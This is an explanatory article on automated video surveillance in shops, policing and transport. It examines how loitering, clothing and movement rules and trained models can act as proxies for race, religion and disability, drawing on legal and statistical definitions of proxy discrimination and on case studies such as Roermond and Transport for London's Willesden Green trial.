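# Loitering, clothing and demeanour as proxies for race and other protected characteristics in automated surveillance

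## How camera software singles people out

Video analytics is software that turns camera footage into detections, tracks, descriptions and alerts. Shops, transport operators and police forces run it, often on cameras they first installed only to record. Some of these systems flag people as suspicious because of how long they stay in a place, what they wear or how they move. These cues can differ between groups that discrimination law protects. Religion shapes how some people dress, and a disability can change how a person walks or how long an errand takes. A system may therefore treat a protected group worse even if it receives no data on anyone's race, religion or disability.

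For decades surveillance cameras only recorded, and someone looked at the tape after a theft. Watching live video is tedious, and people do it badly. *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* (Stanley, 2019), a study for the American Civil Liberties Union, cited US Justice Department experts who found that most people's attention falls well below an acceptable level after 20 minutes of watching monitors. Stanley argued that video had become cheap to collect but was still expensive to watch, and that software was about to remove the cost of watching. Vendors were already advertising products that could pick out loiterers and note people's clothing, gender, race and age.

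### From the door to the alert

Intel's *How It Works*, a technical description of the chipmaker's loss prevention system for shops, sets out every step that can occur between a shopper's arrival and an alert. Intel offers the system to developers as a demonstration, and warns in *Suspicious Activity Detection* against using it in a working shop without further validation and a compliance review. Commercial vendors seldom publish their designs in such detail.

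One model finds the people in each camera image and draws a box around each person. A second model links the shopper's boxes across images and cameras, so that the shopper keeps a single number for the whole visit, without using their name. This linking, which engineers call re-identification, compares how people look in different views. It relies a good deal on clothing, since a ceiling camera often gets no clear view of a face.

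The software uses the track to compute features, which are measured properties of a person or scene that a system uses to make decisions. The shop has divided its floor into zones and marked the razor shelf as "high value". The software measures the shopper's dwell time, which is how long they stay in that zone. Throughout the visit, it also records which zones the shopper has entered, how often they have returned to the same shelf, and whether they have been to the checkout.

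Written rules then compare the record with limits that the shop has chosen. Intel's version covers five activities:

- staying in a high-value zone for longer than a set number of seconds
- returning to the same high-value zone a set number of times
- leaving the shop after visiting such a zone without passing the checkout
- entering a restricted area
- concealing merchandise

All but the last of these need only position and time. If the limit at the razor shelf is 60 seconds and a shopper spends 70 seconds there comparing prices, the software sends a loitering alert.

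Detecting concealment takes more steps. While the shopper stands at the shelf, the system saves cropped pictures of them. A pose model reduces each picture to pose data, a stick-figure record of joint positions without skin, face or clothing, and tests whether a hand is close to the body or a pocket. If the shopper takes out a phone to check a shopping list and then puts it back in a coat pocket, the hand position passes this test, and the pictures go to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images or video and answers questions about them in words. Unlike the pose data, these pictures show the shopper's skin colour and clothes. The model returns a written justification and a confidence score, and the system records the result as suspicious or not.

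An alert is a message telling staff or police that the system has flagged a person. In Intel's design, it appears on a dashboard with the shopper's number, the zone and a severity level. The system keeps the pictures as evidence if it suspects concealment. It also suppresses repeat alerts so that one long stop at the shelf does not fill the screen.

A person receives a clip already labelled "suspicious" and decides what to do next. A shop assistant can offer the shopper help, keep an eye on them, call a guard or the police, or do nothing. These are very different outcomes for someone who came in for razor blades. Many shops restrict the choice. *The Impact of Retail Theft & Violence Report 2025* (2025), a survey by the National Retail Federation, the trade body of US retailers, reports that companies were limiting which employees may approach or stop a suspect because they feared for their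 staff's safety.

### Rules, trained models and questions in words

Intel's system mixes several techniques, as many products do. They differ in who defines suspicion, and in whether anyone can read the definition afterwards.

Written rules are the easiest to inspect. Avigilon's *Create rules for loitering* (2023), a manual page from a maker of security cameras and video software, describes how an operator builds a rule from menus. The operator picks a type of object, such as a person or a vehicle, draws a box on the camera view and sets a time from 3 seconds to 999 hours, with a default of 60 seconds. For people, the operator can also choose a gender and include or exclude certain colours of clothing on the upper or lower body. Another version of the page with the same date, Avigilon's *How to* (2023), has the colour options but no gender option. An operator could use these menus to write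 a rule for people in black tops who stay by a doorway for a minute. It might be a bad rule, but anyone with access to the settings could find it and see exactly what it does.

Nobody writes down the criterion that a trained model applies. Developers collect footage, label it, and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. The French company Veesion sells a model of this kind, which picks out gestures that commonly precede theft and sends staff a short video on their phones. Veesion trained it on many hours of footage of shoplifting, according to SAN's *Stores test AI-powered shoplifting prediction software*. The company uses no face recognition, and it answers worries about racial bias by saying that the software analyses only body movement. Whether such a model flags the razor buyer for putting a phone in a pocket depends on how closely the movement resembles the thefts in the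 training footage.

Developers can also train a model on what is usual in a scene and have it flag whatever differs. In *Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination*, an article for the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril described police systems whose developers supplied scenes they considered normal and abnormal, and left the program to find the patterns that separate them. The program may find patterns that no programmer had in mind. A model trained only on ordinary days is even less specific, because it can flag something just for being rare.

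Most evidence on how trained models perform in shops comes from the companies that sell them. SAN reported that Veesion's co-founder Benoît Koenig put the share of relevant alerts above 85 percent, a figure that depends on what the shops counted as relevant. Security Magazine described a trial at a liquor store in Washington, DC, in which an employee posing as a thief pocketed a bottle of wine and the owner had the clip within 30 seconds. A staged theft is a fair test of whether the software can catch a real one, but it doesn't show how often the software flags customers who pocket their own phones.

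With vision-language models, the developer again describes in words what to look for, though in much vaguer words than those of a loitering rule. The model applies this instruction, known as a prompt, to the footage. In *MoG-VLM* (2026), one model captions the images and a second sorts the captions into normal and anomalous. The prompt lists fairly concrete events such as fighting, fire and car crashes, but also "suspicious behavior", which it defines as "inappropriate running, chasing, panic, fleeing". The model must judge when running is inappropriate. A prompt in *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026) leaves more to the model's judgement. It instructs the model to "apply your own knowledge of what constitutes deviant behavior" and to answer with a single digit, without giving its reasoning. A second prompt in the same work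 instead lists specific acts, including shooting and arson.

The wording of a prompt can change how a model classifies a video. In *Unlocking Vision-Language Models for Video Anomaly Detection via Fine-Grained Prompting* (2025), a model misjudged a video when the prompt was abstract but classified it correctly when the prompt named actions such as punching. Researchers wrote these prompts for collections of test clips, and commercial products may use quite different ones. Still, when a prompt asks an open question about deviance, what counts as deviant depends on whatever associations the model learned in training, and a one-digit answer gives staff nothing to check it against.

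### Why this is not face recognition

Face recognition compares a face with a stored list of faces and reports a match. In July 2026, *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026) reported that Facewatch, whose system runs in British shops, would soon alert police about four seconds after a listed person walked in. A shopper who is not on a list should not trigger an alert unless the software mistakes them for someone else. Behaviour detection has no list, so it can flag any visitor, including one who has never been in the shop before. Intel's *Store-wide Loss Prevention* presents the matching of "persons of interest" and the detection of suspicious activity as separate applications, though a shop can run both.

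### Who uses behaviour detection, and what for

Among large US retailers the technology was still at an early stage in 2025. The NRF survey, which ran from June to August of that year, drew answers from 70 companies with about a quarter of all US retail sales between them. They reported how far they had got with each technology:

| Stage | AI detection of suspicious behaviour | Face recognition |
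|---|---|---|
| Never considered | 25% | 28% |
| Researching | 45% | 26% |
| Researched, chose not to implement | 11% | 28% |
| Piloting or testing | 11% | 9% |
| In progress | 5% | 2% |
| Fully operational | 2% | 7% |

Two percent of a sample this size is one or two companies. Far more companies had considered and rejected face recognition than behaviour detection.

Vendors' counts are much larger but compatible with the NRF survey, because vendors count individual shops in many countries, including corner stores, while the NRF counted big American companies. Veesion claims more than 6,000 shops worldwide, and in February 2026 SPAR International (2026) announced a partnership that makes the software available to the grocery chain's licensed operators. Everseen's *What Vision AI can do for retail businesses* reports more than 10,000 shops and 150,000 checkouts. That total includes a milder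 use of cameras, in which a self-checkout screen prompts customers to correct a missed scan themselves. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a separate Everseen product for the shelves monitors high-value aisles and alerts staff to anyone acting suspiciously.

The British frozen food chain Iceland, which has over 1,000 shops, uses camera software to reduce theft. Iceland puts its losses from theft at around £20 million a year, according to Retail Times' *Iceland partners with SAI, leveraging AI Visual Language Model* (2026), and its head of loss prevention, Andy Edwards, wanted it to become "the second choice on the High Street to steal from". SAI's system applies a vision-language model to footage from Iceland's existing cameras. It targets concealment, eating in the shop and sweeping goods off shelves, and The Retail Bulletin reported that staff receive images and a location on their handheld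 terminals within 8 seconds of the system confirming suspicious activity. According to the announcement, the system cut losses by 80%. SecurityBrief UK added that this figure applies to only some of Iceland's shops, and that Iceland has used the system most in its 100 worst-performing shops. Shops with exceptionally bad figures tend to improve somewhat whatever anyone does, so the effect elsewhere is probably smaller. The fall in losses also does not measure how many honest customers the system flagged.

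Retailers have a serious case for wanting such software. The British Retail Consortium (BRC), the trade body for UK shops, counted 1,600 incidents of violence and abuse against shopworkers a day in the year to August 2025, down from 2,000 the year before but up from 455 in 2019–20 (BRC, 2026). Its members detected 5.5 million thefts in a year. The BRC noted that official statistics, which include only reported crime, showed 509,566 shoplifting offences in 2025. In the United States, companies that track threats and violence against employees during thefts told the National Retail Federation that these rose 17% between 2023 and 2024. Retailers argue that an early warning lets staff step in before a theft turns into a confrontation.

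In the United States, however, shoplifting incidents fell 12.4% in 2025, according to NRF (2026), which credits investment in technology and training. That explanation may be right, but the survey did not compare shops with and without camera software, and its sponsor, Sensormatic, sells security systems to retailers.

Information about police use is older and less complete. Around 2020, Kayser-Bril found that at least 11 local police forces in Europe used software to analyse camera images, in cities including Warsaw, Mannheim, Toulouse and Kortrijk. The forces wanted alerts to theft, assault, gatherings of aggressive groups and cars in bus lanes. The true number of forces may well have been higher, because police did not have to disclose such systems and authorities rarely published the calls for tenders. Transport operators are concerned with safety as well as crime. When Transport for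 London tried the software at an Underground station in 2022 and 2023, one aim was to spot people on the tracks.

### The terms of discrimination law

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race, ethnic origin, religion, sex or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. The list varies by country and usually does not include poverty or homelessness.

Direct discrimination, called disparate treatment in US law, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. A guard who follows the razor buyer around the shop because the buyer is Black discriminates directly.

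Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage and the organisation applying the rule cannot justify it. The comparable term in US law is disparate impact. The 60-second limit at the razor shelf is the same for everyone, but it may disproportionately flag shoppers who walk with a stick or need longer to read a label because of poor sight. The shop would then have to justify the limit, under tests that differ between legal systems.

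## What makes a feature a proxy

A proxy is a feature, or set of features, that stands in for a protected characteristic. Anyone who says that a neutral rule, such as the 60-second limit, disadvantages a protected group has to show a link between what the software measures and that characteristic.

"Stands in" is ambiguous, as *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) shows with two sentences about lending. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" describes a place where neighbourhoods are segregated, so that an address gives a good guess at race. "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" describes a particular model. The first can be true without the second, because zip codes can reveal race in a city even if no lender there uses them.

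### Capacity and use

Proxy capacity is how well someone could recover a protected characteristic from a feature. Proxy use is how much a system's output depends on the part of a feature that carries information about the protected characteristic. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) adapts both concepts from Tschantz and bases a test for EU discrimination law on them.

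Their example of capacity without use is a collection of face photographs. An algorithm could probably predict skin colour from the photographs, but a system trained on them doesn't necessarily treat people differently by colour. The cropped pictures that Intel's software saves at the razor shelf also have high capacity, because they show the shopper's skin. But if the vision-language model's answer depends only on where the hand goes, the system doesn't use that capacity.

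Conversely, suppose a shop manager wrongly believes that a certain ethnic group favours red caps, and writes a rule that sends an alert for every red cap. The cap determines who triggers an alert, which is all that Tschantz requires for use. Its capacity is zero because people of every group wear red caps equally often. There is no proxy use on the stricter definition above either, because no part of the feature carries information about ethnicity. The manager still meant to single out a group, and Tschantz notes that one may want to prohibit features chosen on such mistaken beliefs.

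Capacity also depends on where one measures it. Tschantz imagines a feature that has no correlation with a group worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. Similarly, if a vendor sells one model to shops in many towns, the model's clothing features may be strongly correlated with a protected group in some shops and not at all in others.

### How much a feature reveals

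A short formula gives a feel for degrees of capacity. Let π be the group's share of the population, and suppose that a value is B times as common in the group as outside it. The group's share among people with that value is then

Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, derived this formula from Bayes' rule to set thresholds for features in lending models. Without knowing the feature's value, the odds that a person belongs to the group are π to 1 − π. Learning the value multiplies those odds by B, and converting the new odds to a share gives the formula. Sharma works for the lending company Upstart, which funded the research and has patents pending on the method, but the formula itself is ordinary probability.

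The numbers in the next three examples are invented. Suppose a group makes up 13% of shoppers, and 20% of its members wear a hooded top, compared with 10% of everyone else. B is then 2. Among 1,000 shoppers, 26 of the group's 130 members wear one, as do 87 of the other 870 shoppers. The group therefore makes up 26 of the 113 people in hooded tops, or 23%, which is well above its 13% share of all shoppers. But a guess that someone in a hooded top belongs to the group would still be wrong about three times in four.

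Suppose instead that the feature is a religious headscarf, and that the group makes up 6% of the population. If 20% of its members wear the headscarf and only one in a thousand other people do, B is 200, and the formula gives a 93% probability that a wearer belongs to the group.

Several weak cues can combine into a strong proxy. Suppose a group makes up 13% of the population, and each of five cues is twice as common in the group as outside it. If the cues are independent both among members and among non-members, the combination of all five is 32 times as common in the group as outside it. The group's share of the people who show the cues rises from 23% with one cue to 37%, 54%, 71% and 83% as the others are added. If people who wear hooded tops usually wear trainers too, the trainers add little information.

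The formula also leaves out how many people show the whole combination. With five cues as rare as the hooded top, about three group members in 10,000 would show them all. If each cue appears on 80% of members and 40% of others, B is still 2, but about a third of the group shows all five.

Weerts and colleagues call a single feature that reveals a protected characteristic a simple proxy, and a combination of features that does so a complex proxy. In their example, a boys' school began to admit girls in a certain year. After a while, the school's name alone reveals little about a former pupil's sex, and a graduation year alone reveals nothing. Together, the school's name and an early enough graduation year show that the former pupil is male. They also point to location data, because visits to places of worship, single-sex toilets or toilets for disabled people can each reveal a protected characteristic.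 A camera system that records which zones a person has visited collects such data.

A feature can have a weak overall association with a protected characteristic even when one of its values almost identifies the group. Weerts and colleagues examined a US census dataset of 48,842 people that records each person's relationship to the householder. "Husband" covered 19,715 men and one woman, and "wife" covered 2,328 women and three men. The feature still scored only 0.271 on a measure of association with sex that runs from 0 to 1, because other categories, such as "not in family", mix the sexes. Sharma got a similar result with artificial data in which 1% of people carried a rare value. At the strongest setting, 92% of those people belonged to the protected group, but the ordinary correlation was only 0.19. Wearing a headscarf is likewise strong evidence of a person's religion, even though not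 wearing one is almost no evidence.

A cut-off for "too revealing" also has to allow for the size of the group. If a feature counted as a proxy only when 95% of the people with some value of it belonged to the group, that value would have to be 19 times as common inside the group as outside it for a group that makes up half the population. For a group that makes up 3%, it would have to be about 614 times as common, so the rule would protect small minorities least. Sharma therefore fixes B and lets the required share vary with the size of the group.

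### How the main definitions differ

Researchers broadly agree that a proxy needs capacity. They disagree about how to measure it and about what else has to be true. Tschantz sorted the earlier definitions into seven elements, set out here for a headscarf and a system that sends alerts:

| Element | What it means for the headscarf |
|---|---|
| Capacity | The headscarf reveals religion |
| Proxy use | Wearing one changes the chance of an alert |
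| Target unused | The system does not use religion itself |
| Bottom line impact | Alerts are associated with religion |
| Consequential | The response to headscarves causes that association |
| Substituting | The system responds to headscarves because it does not use religion |
| Capacity-induced use | The system responds to headscarves because they reveal religion |

Tschantz found no combination of these elements that is both necessary and sufficient. The term fits better when more of them hold, and when they hold more strongly. Capacity alone is too weak a test because almost anything interesting about a person correlates at least slightly with race, so an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and call nearly every feature a proxy. Tschantz concluded that "proxy discrimination" names a cluster of real concerns but is a poor tool for sorting features into permitted and prohibited.

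*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives a definition of a proxy that software can check. A proxy is an intermediate calculation inside a program that is strongly associated with the protected group and also influences the final output. The association must run both ways, so that the calculation and the group each predict the other. Suppose a bank lends in two zip codes, one mostly white and one mostly Black, and refuses applicants from two others with the same split. The bank uses zip codes, which reveal race, but the division between accepted and refused zip codes is unrelated to race, so the two-way test rightly clears it.

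Another bank favours the white zip codes and hides this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing. Race and loan offers are unrelated in both banks' results. Only someone who can read the second bank's program will find the calculation that separates white zip codes from Black ones.

The two-way requirement has a cost. In the invented example above, 80% of the religious group wear no headscarf, so religion predicts the headscarf badly and the association comes out weak. Weerts and colleagues ask for less here: a link that holds for only part of a protected group is enough. That suits surveillance better. A woman whom the software flags for her headscarf is no better off because most people of her religion don't wear one. (Weerts and colleagues are stricter about how tight the link must be before a proxy amounts to direct discrimination, which is a legal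 matter for a later section.)

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a diagram of causes and effects. A proxy, for them, is something that the protected characteristic influences and that people decide to label as a proxy. A system with output R is free of discrimination based on a proxy P if changing P by intervention leaves the distribution of R unchanged:

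P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′

The "do" means setting the value from outside and letting everything that depends on it change accordingly, rather than comparing people who already differ in that value. For example, wheelchair use could be the proxy for disability, and time spent at the razor shelf could be the feature. Anyone put in a wheelchair would need longer at a high shelf, so the loitering rule fails the test even if the software never detects wheelchairs.

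In the simplest version of their model, where effects are linear, the correction is to subtract the proxy's effect. If a wheelchair adds 20 seconds on average (another invented figure), a wheelchair user who stays 75 seconds counts as having stayed 55, which is under the limit. The system has to detect the wheelchair to make this correction. The correction also applies only to the labelled proxy, so a shopper who reads packaging slowly because of poor sight gets no allowance.

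The causal account depends on having the right diagram, and it may be too narrow. In Tschantz's counterexample, an employer wants to avoid workers with high medical costs, so it asks applicants to be willing to gather shopping trolleys. Good health causes both this willingness and low medical costs, but neither causes the other. Most people would call the trolley question a proxy, but the causal definition would exclude it.

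### Mere correlates and legitimate predictors

A mere correlate differs in frequency between groups but does not stand in for group membership. For example, the colour of shoppers' phone cases may vary a little with age, but a system that ignores phone cases is not using their colour as a proxy for age.

Features that a system does use are harder to classify, because some predict the outcome directly and also differ between groups. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant. The variant is more common in some racial groups, but a doctor who uses the test to predict sickle-cell anaemia is not using it as a substitute for race.

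Weerts and colleagues recount a criterion from the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, under which a feature is a proxy for a protected characteristic if its link to that characteristic helps make it predictive. If women drive more carefully than men and more often work part-time, a car insurer that charges part-time workers less is using part-time work as a proxy for sex. In their contrasting example, a hiring program scores the vocabulary in application letters. Education affects vocabulary and may also affect whether people are religious, so the program could disadvantage religious applicants. But vocabulary is useful to the program because of its link to education, not religion, so Prince and Schwarcz would not call it a proxy for religion. The harm may still amount to indirect discrimination.

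One can apply the criterion by comparing people within the same group. If part-time work predicts claims overall but not among women alone or among men alone, it is only a proxy for sex. Slipping unpaid razors into a coat should easily pass this test. It predicts theft among people of any religion or ethnicity because it is a step in the theft, and it would remain a legitimate predictor even if one group did it more often in a particular shop.

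Biased records can make this check unreliable. A shop knows only about the thefts that someone noticed. If its guards follow women in headscarves, they will catch a larger share of the thieves among those women, and wearing a headscarf will then predict recorded theft even among women of the same religion. The feature would seem useful, although the guards' habits had produced the correlation.

Even with good records, it isn't always possible to tell whether a feature is acting as a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues discuss admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall acceptance rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, women did slightly better. Kilbertus and colleagues call choice of department a "resolving variable" if people accept its effect as non-discriminatory. They prove that, in general, no statistic computed from the data can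 determine whether the protected characteristic also affects a decision through routes that people haven't accepted as non-discriminatory, because different chains of cause and effect can produce identical data. Datta and colleagues likewise leave it to human experts to judge which uses of a proxy are acceptable.

### Three origins

Someone can deliberately choose a feature because of what it reveals about a group. The police in the Dutch city of Roermond did so in their Sensing project, which from 2019 used roadside cameras to look for pickpockets and shoplifters on their way to a shopping centre. According to Amnesty International's *We Sense Trouble* (2020), which draws on police documents and an interview with two senior officers, the target was "mobile banditry", the police's term for property crime that they attributed mainly to Eastern Europeans. An internal police study also linked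 it to Roma, although the Dutch police do not record suspects' ethnicity.

The police turned this profile into rules that software could match against camera data. A car could earn points for its route (such as from Germany towards the shopping centre), for carrying several people, for being a small white German rental car, or for links to earlier crimes. In 2018 the police said a Romanian number plate also earned points. A high enough total sent a "hit" to patrol officers, who could ignore it or try to stop the car. Amnesty International found that officers looked at the passengers first, and that their decision depended on their own idea of what a mobile bandit looks like.

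The Dutch justice minister denied that the project discriminated. Oudshoorn (2021), in *Reactie Amnesty International op kabinetsreactie rapport ‘We Sense Trouble’*, a reply to parliament from the director of Amnesty's Dutch branch, quotes the minister's reasoning. Police figures showed that the offenders came mainly from Britain, Romania and Bulgaria, and the plate's country was "therefore" one of the characteristics in the profile, though it could not produce a hit by itself. That last point is a weak defence, as Oudshoorn argued, because any rule in a points system can tip the total. If a hit takes ten points and a foreign plate earns three, a car with eight points from other rules produces a hit only if it has a foreign plate. The minister's use of the police figures comes close to conceding that the plate was included for what it indicated about people's origin. It would still be a deliberately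 chosen proxy even though the aim was to catch thieves and nothing in the minister's account suggests hostility.

An Eastern European number plate may not have been a good indicator of a pickpocket or shoplifter. By late 2019 the police were saying that Eastern European pickpockets and shoplifters mostly used cars with German plates and rarely drove ones with Eastern European plates. In the last quarter of that year the system led to 20 checks, ten of which fit the profile, and Oudshoorn could not establish how many had any criminal consequence. The police admitted to Amnesty International that the project's design did not let them properly measure whether it prevented theft.

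A shop might write a rule that flags long, loose coats because they can hide stolen goods, without considering people whose religion calls for loose clothing. The coat is not a proxy on Prince and Schwarcz's criterion, because the shop's reason has nothing to do with religion. But the coat can still indicate religion, and alerts will fall more heavily on people who dress that way. Default settings can have the same effect. An operator who keeps Avigilon's default loitering limit may never have asked whom it affects.

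A model can learn a proxy from its training data. If the clips labelled as theft show one ethnic group more often than the clips labelled as normal, any visible cue to that group will help the model match the labels, and the model may come to rely on it. Leaving ethnicity out of the data does not prevent this, and can even make the model rely on the cue more, because the cue then supplies the missing information.

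A learned proxy can also be spread over several features. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, studied models that add up weighted inputs. They count part of such a sum as a proxy if its squared correlation with the protected characteristic and its influence (its variance divided by the variance of the output) each pass a threshold. In their illustration, one input correlates too weakly with the protected characteristic to count, and another correlates strongly but has too little influence. However, 70% of the first input's contribution added to all of the second's passes both thresholds, so checking the inputs one at a time would miss the proxy.

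The people who run such a model may not know that it relies on a proxy, and legal scholars disagree about how much this excuses them. Tschantz reports that Alexander and Cole hesitate to condemn an organisation that doesn't know why its method works. Once it finds out, they see little moral difference between continuing to use the method and having chosen the proxy deliberately. Westreich and Grimmelmann object to making liability depend on knowledge, because companies would then have a reason not to examine their models closely.

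## Loitering: time spent in a place

How long people stay in a place depends on whether they own a car, have a home to go to or can walk fast, and these circumstances differ between protected groups. Dwell time can therefore indicate group membership even though a timer records nothing about a person's skin, clothes or body. This can happen even if nobody chose to measure it for that reason.

### How software detects loitering

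The simplest detector, the one at the razor shelf, uses a zone, a track, a timer and a threshold. It measures time exactly but can assign that time to the wrong person, because the timer follows a track rather than a person. If the tracker loses a shopper behind a pillar and gives them a new number, the timer starts again from zero. If the tracker confuses two people in similar coats, the detector may add their stays together and send an alert about someone who has just arrived.

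Other detectors try to separate loitering from ordinary walking and waiting. Nikouei, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *I-SAFE*, built one for a university campus after asking campus police what makes them suspicious. Their software measures the hour, how long a person has been in the picture, how often they change speed and direction, and how many people are present. It sorts each measurement into classes such as low, medium and high. A value can belong to two classes to different degrees. For example, five people count fully as medium activity and to a degree of 0.27 as high, so the software treats the scene as medium.

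A set of 27 rules then combines the classes. For example, a medium stay with many changes of direction or speed counts as highly suspicious if the hour rates as high, but as average if it rates as low. The output is a score from 0 to 100%, and an administrator sets the score that raises an alarm.

The police had also mentioned appearance, clothing and smell as things that draw an officer's attention. Nikouei and colleagues left these out to limit profiling. That removes some obvious proxies, but the rules are still based on the officers' judgement about movement. The officers thought that people who know where they are going walk straight and at a reasonable pace, and that turning around "without an apparent destination" should raise an alarm. A burglar choosing a door might turn around like this, but so might a visitor who can't find the right building. In a sample comparison, a person walking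 at 3 am started with a higher score than one walking at 11 am, so a night cleaner walking to work at that hour would also start with a higher score.

A model trained on what is usual in a scene has no written threshold. At a bus stop where most people leave within five minutes, it may flag someone who has missed the bus and is waiting for the next one. Software can treat vehicles similarly. The ACLU (2025) reported that Flock, a US company whose cameras record passing cars and their number plates, was apparently analysing driving patterns to identify suspicious ones.

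### The trial at Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL) tested dwell-time rules on passengers at Willesden Green, a local Underground station, from October 2022 to September 2023. *Smart Stations*, TfL's partly redacted review of the trial, describes software that analysed live images from the station's roughly 20-year-old cameras and sent alerts to supervisors' screens.

The dwell-time rules were there to protect people. TfL set the limits with its safeguarding specialists, and based some of them on how people had behaved before suicide attempts on the network. These rules and one other safeguarding rule, for leaning over the platform edge, produced the following alerts:

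| What the software looked for | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Standing over the yellow line for more than 30 seconds | 2,194 |
| Sitting on a bench for more than 10 minutes | 1,953 |
| Staying in a "safeguarding area" for more than 10 minutes | 433 |
| Leaning over the platform edge | 39 |
| "Loitering", presumably the rule for more than 15 minutes in the ticket hall | 20 |

The two ten-minute rules produced 2,386 alerts, about half of the total, or six to seven a day. This figure includes tests in which TfL staff acted out the behaviour.

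Staff acknowledged 36% of the safeguarding alerts, compared with 63% of those for crime and antisocial behaviour. Use of the system was voluntary, a small group of supervisors did not want to use it, and responses declined in the later months. Some supervisors acknowledged alerts hours or even days late, when a warning that someone on a platform may be suicidal is of little use. TfL responded to the delays by having the system close any alert after an hour.

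Supervisors could mark an alert as valid and needing action, valid but needing no action, or invalid. "Invalid" meant that the software had misidentified the behaviour, so an alert was valid if a passenger sat on a bench for 11 minutes to finish a phone call. Over the whole trial, supervisors marked only 1% of alerts as invalid. The review does not state how many bench alerts led a supervisor to act, so readers cannot tell from it how often a long stay meant that a person needed help.

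TfL's litter detector illustrates the difference. It was very accurate at finding newspapers and paper cups, but its alerts frustrated staff so much that TfL switched it off. Other detectors made mistakes. The software could not tell e-scooters from children's scooters, and shadows on the benches in strong sunlight interfered with some detections.

The software also reported parents and children who went through a ticket gate together as fare evaders. TfL noticed because these alerts rose sharply at school travel times, and it set the system to ignore anyone shorter than the gate. An excess of bench alerts for disabled or Black passengers would have been harder to spot. The system blurred faces, although TfL later removed the blurring for suspected fare evaders. The review has no breakdown of alerts by ethnicity, age or disability.

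Transport for London (TfL) wanted to know when a passenger had fallen, so its software sent an alert for anyone on the floor. It found several people who had fallen and needed help, but it also flagged rough sleepers and people begging at both entrances. According to TfL, staff could then monitor them remotely and provide care and assistance. Another operator might use the same alert to move people on.

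After the trial, TfL looked for places to test a different kind of system, according to Enfield Dispatch's *TfL considers using AI to improve passenger safety on platforms*. The plan was based on a trial at Custom House station, where software detects people and objects on the rails. Such a system responds to the danger itself and does not have to infer anything from how long someone waits.

### Who lingers, and why

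Waiting for a bus is an ordinary reason to stand still in public, and some groups do it more than others. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2016, 34% of Black and 27% of Hispanic city-dwellers in the United States used public transport daily or weekly, compared with 14% of white city-dwellers. People who are homeless may have nowhere else to go. The US government's 2024 count found that Black people were about 12% of the population but 32% of those who were homeless.

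Day labourers find work by waiting on street corners and in the car parks of building-supply shops. Valenzuela and colleagues surveyed them across the United States for *On the Corner* (2006) and found that 59% were born in Mexico and 28% in Central America, so a loitering alert in one of those car parks would be a fairly good proxy for national origin.

People with little space at home may spend more time outside. Official figures for England from 2016 to 2019 show that 24% of Bangladeshi households were overcrowded, compared with 2% of White British ones, but they do not measure time spent outside. Teenagers also have few indoor places of their own and little money for cafés, but good figures on how long they stay in monitored places are missing.

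Disability can also lengthen the time someone spends in a station. Willesden Green has no lift, and staff told TfL about wheelchair users who had arrived expecting one. Someone in that position may have to wait for help, and the station's design determines how long that takes. The software detected wheelchairs 59 times during the trial, but TfL did not publish how long any of these passengers stayed.

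These figures all describe people's circumstances, not how long members of a group spend in a camera's zone. That time will vary from place to place, so a threshold that flags bus passengers on the pavement outside a shop may flag none of them inside it.

### What a longer threshold does

An operator who gets too many alerts can raise the time limit. This reduces alerts for everyone, but it can make the remaining ones more unevenly distributed across groups.

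Suppose that members of one group stay in a zone for 4 minutes on average, and members of another for 6. (These numbers are invented.) Suppose also that dwell times follow an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of leaving in the next minute is the same however long someone has already stayed. The share of a group that stays longer than t minutes is then

e^(−t/m)

where m is the group's mean. With these means, the formula gives the following alert rates:

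| Threshold | Mean stay of 4 minutes | Mean stay of 6 minutes | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8% | 19% | 2.3 | 11 points |
| 20 minutes | 0.7% | 3.6% | 5.3 | 3 points |

The ratio between the two rates is e^(t/12), because 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12. Doubling the threshold therefore squares the ratio.

Whether the longer threshold is fairer depends on the measure. Out of 1,000 people in the 6-minute group, 189 trigger an alert at 10 minutes but only 36 at 20 minutes, so the longer threshold spares 153 people an alert. But an alert also becomes stronger evidence that someone belongs to that group. If the group makes up 13% of visitors, then by the formula for proxy capacity it accounts for 26% of the alerts at 10 minutes and 44% at 20.

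Real stays may not follow an exponential distribution. Suppose instead that everyone in one group stays at least 2 minutes and everyone in the other at least 3, and that for longer times t, the shares staying more than t minutes are (2/t)² and (3/t)². The means are again 4 and 6 minutes, but the alert rates are 4% and 9% at 10 minutes, and 1% and 2.25% at 20 minutes, so the ratio stays at 2.25. To predict the effect of a new threshold, the operator therefore has to know how common very long stays are in each group, not just the average stay.

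### Where the cameras are

People can trigger an alert only where there is a camera, so camera placement matters as well as the threshold. Dahir, Sheng and colleagues, in *Surveillance camera prevalence and racial diversity in ten US cities*, ran a detector over 100,000 Google Street View images from each city and had people check every camera it found. They compared the results with census data for areas that typically have between 600 and 2,000 residents.

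The study measured an area's diversity with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of residents in each of five racial groups. An area where everyone belongs to one group scores 0. An even split between two groups scores 0.69, and an even split among all five scores 1.61.

Dahir and colleagues found that, after adjusting for crime, neighbourhoods with a larger share of Black residents had fewer cameras. Cameras were most common in racially mixed areas, not in mostly Black ones, as some theories of policing predict, and their number was more closely related to diversity than to crime. Images from around 2007 and 2019 also showed that cameras increased as white residents moved into mostly non-white areas.

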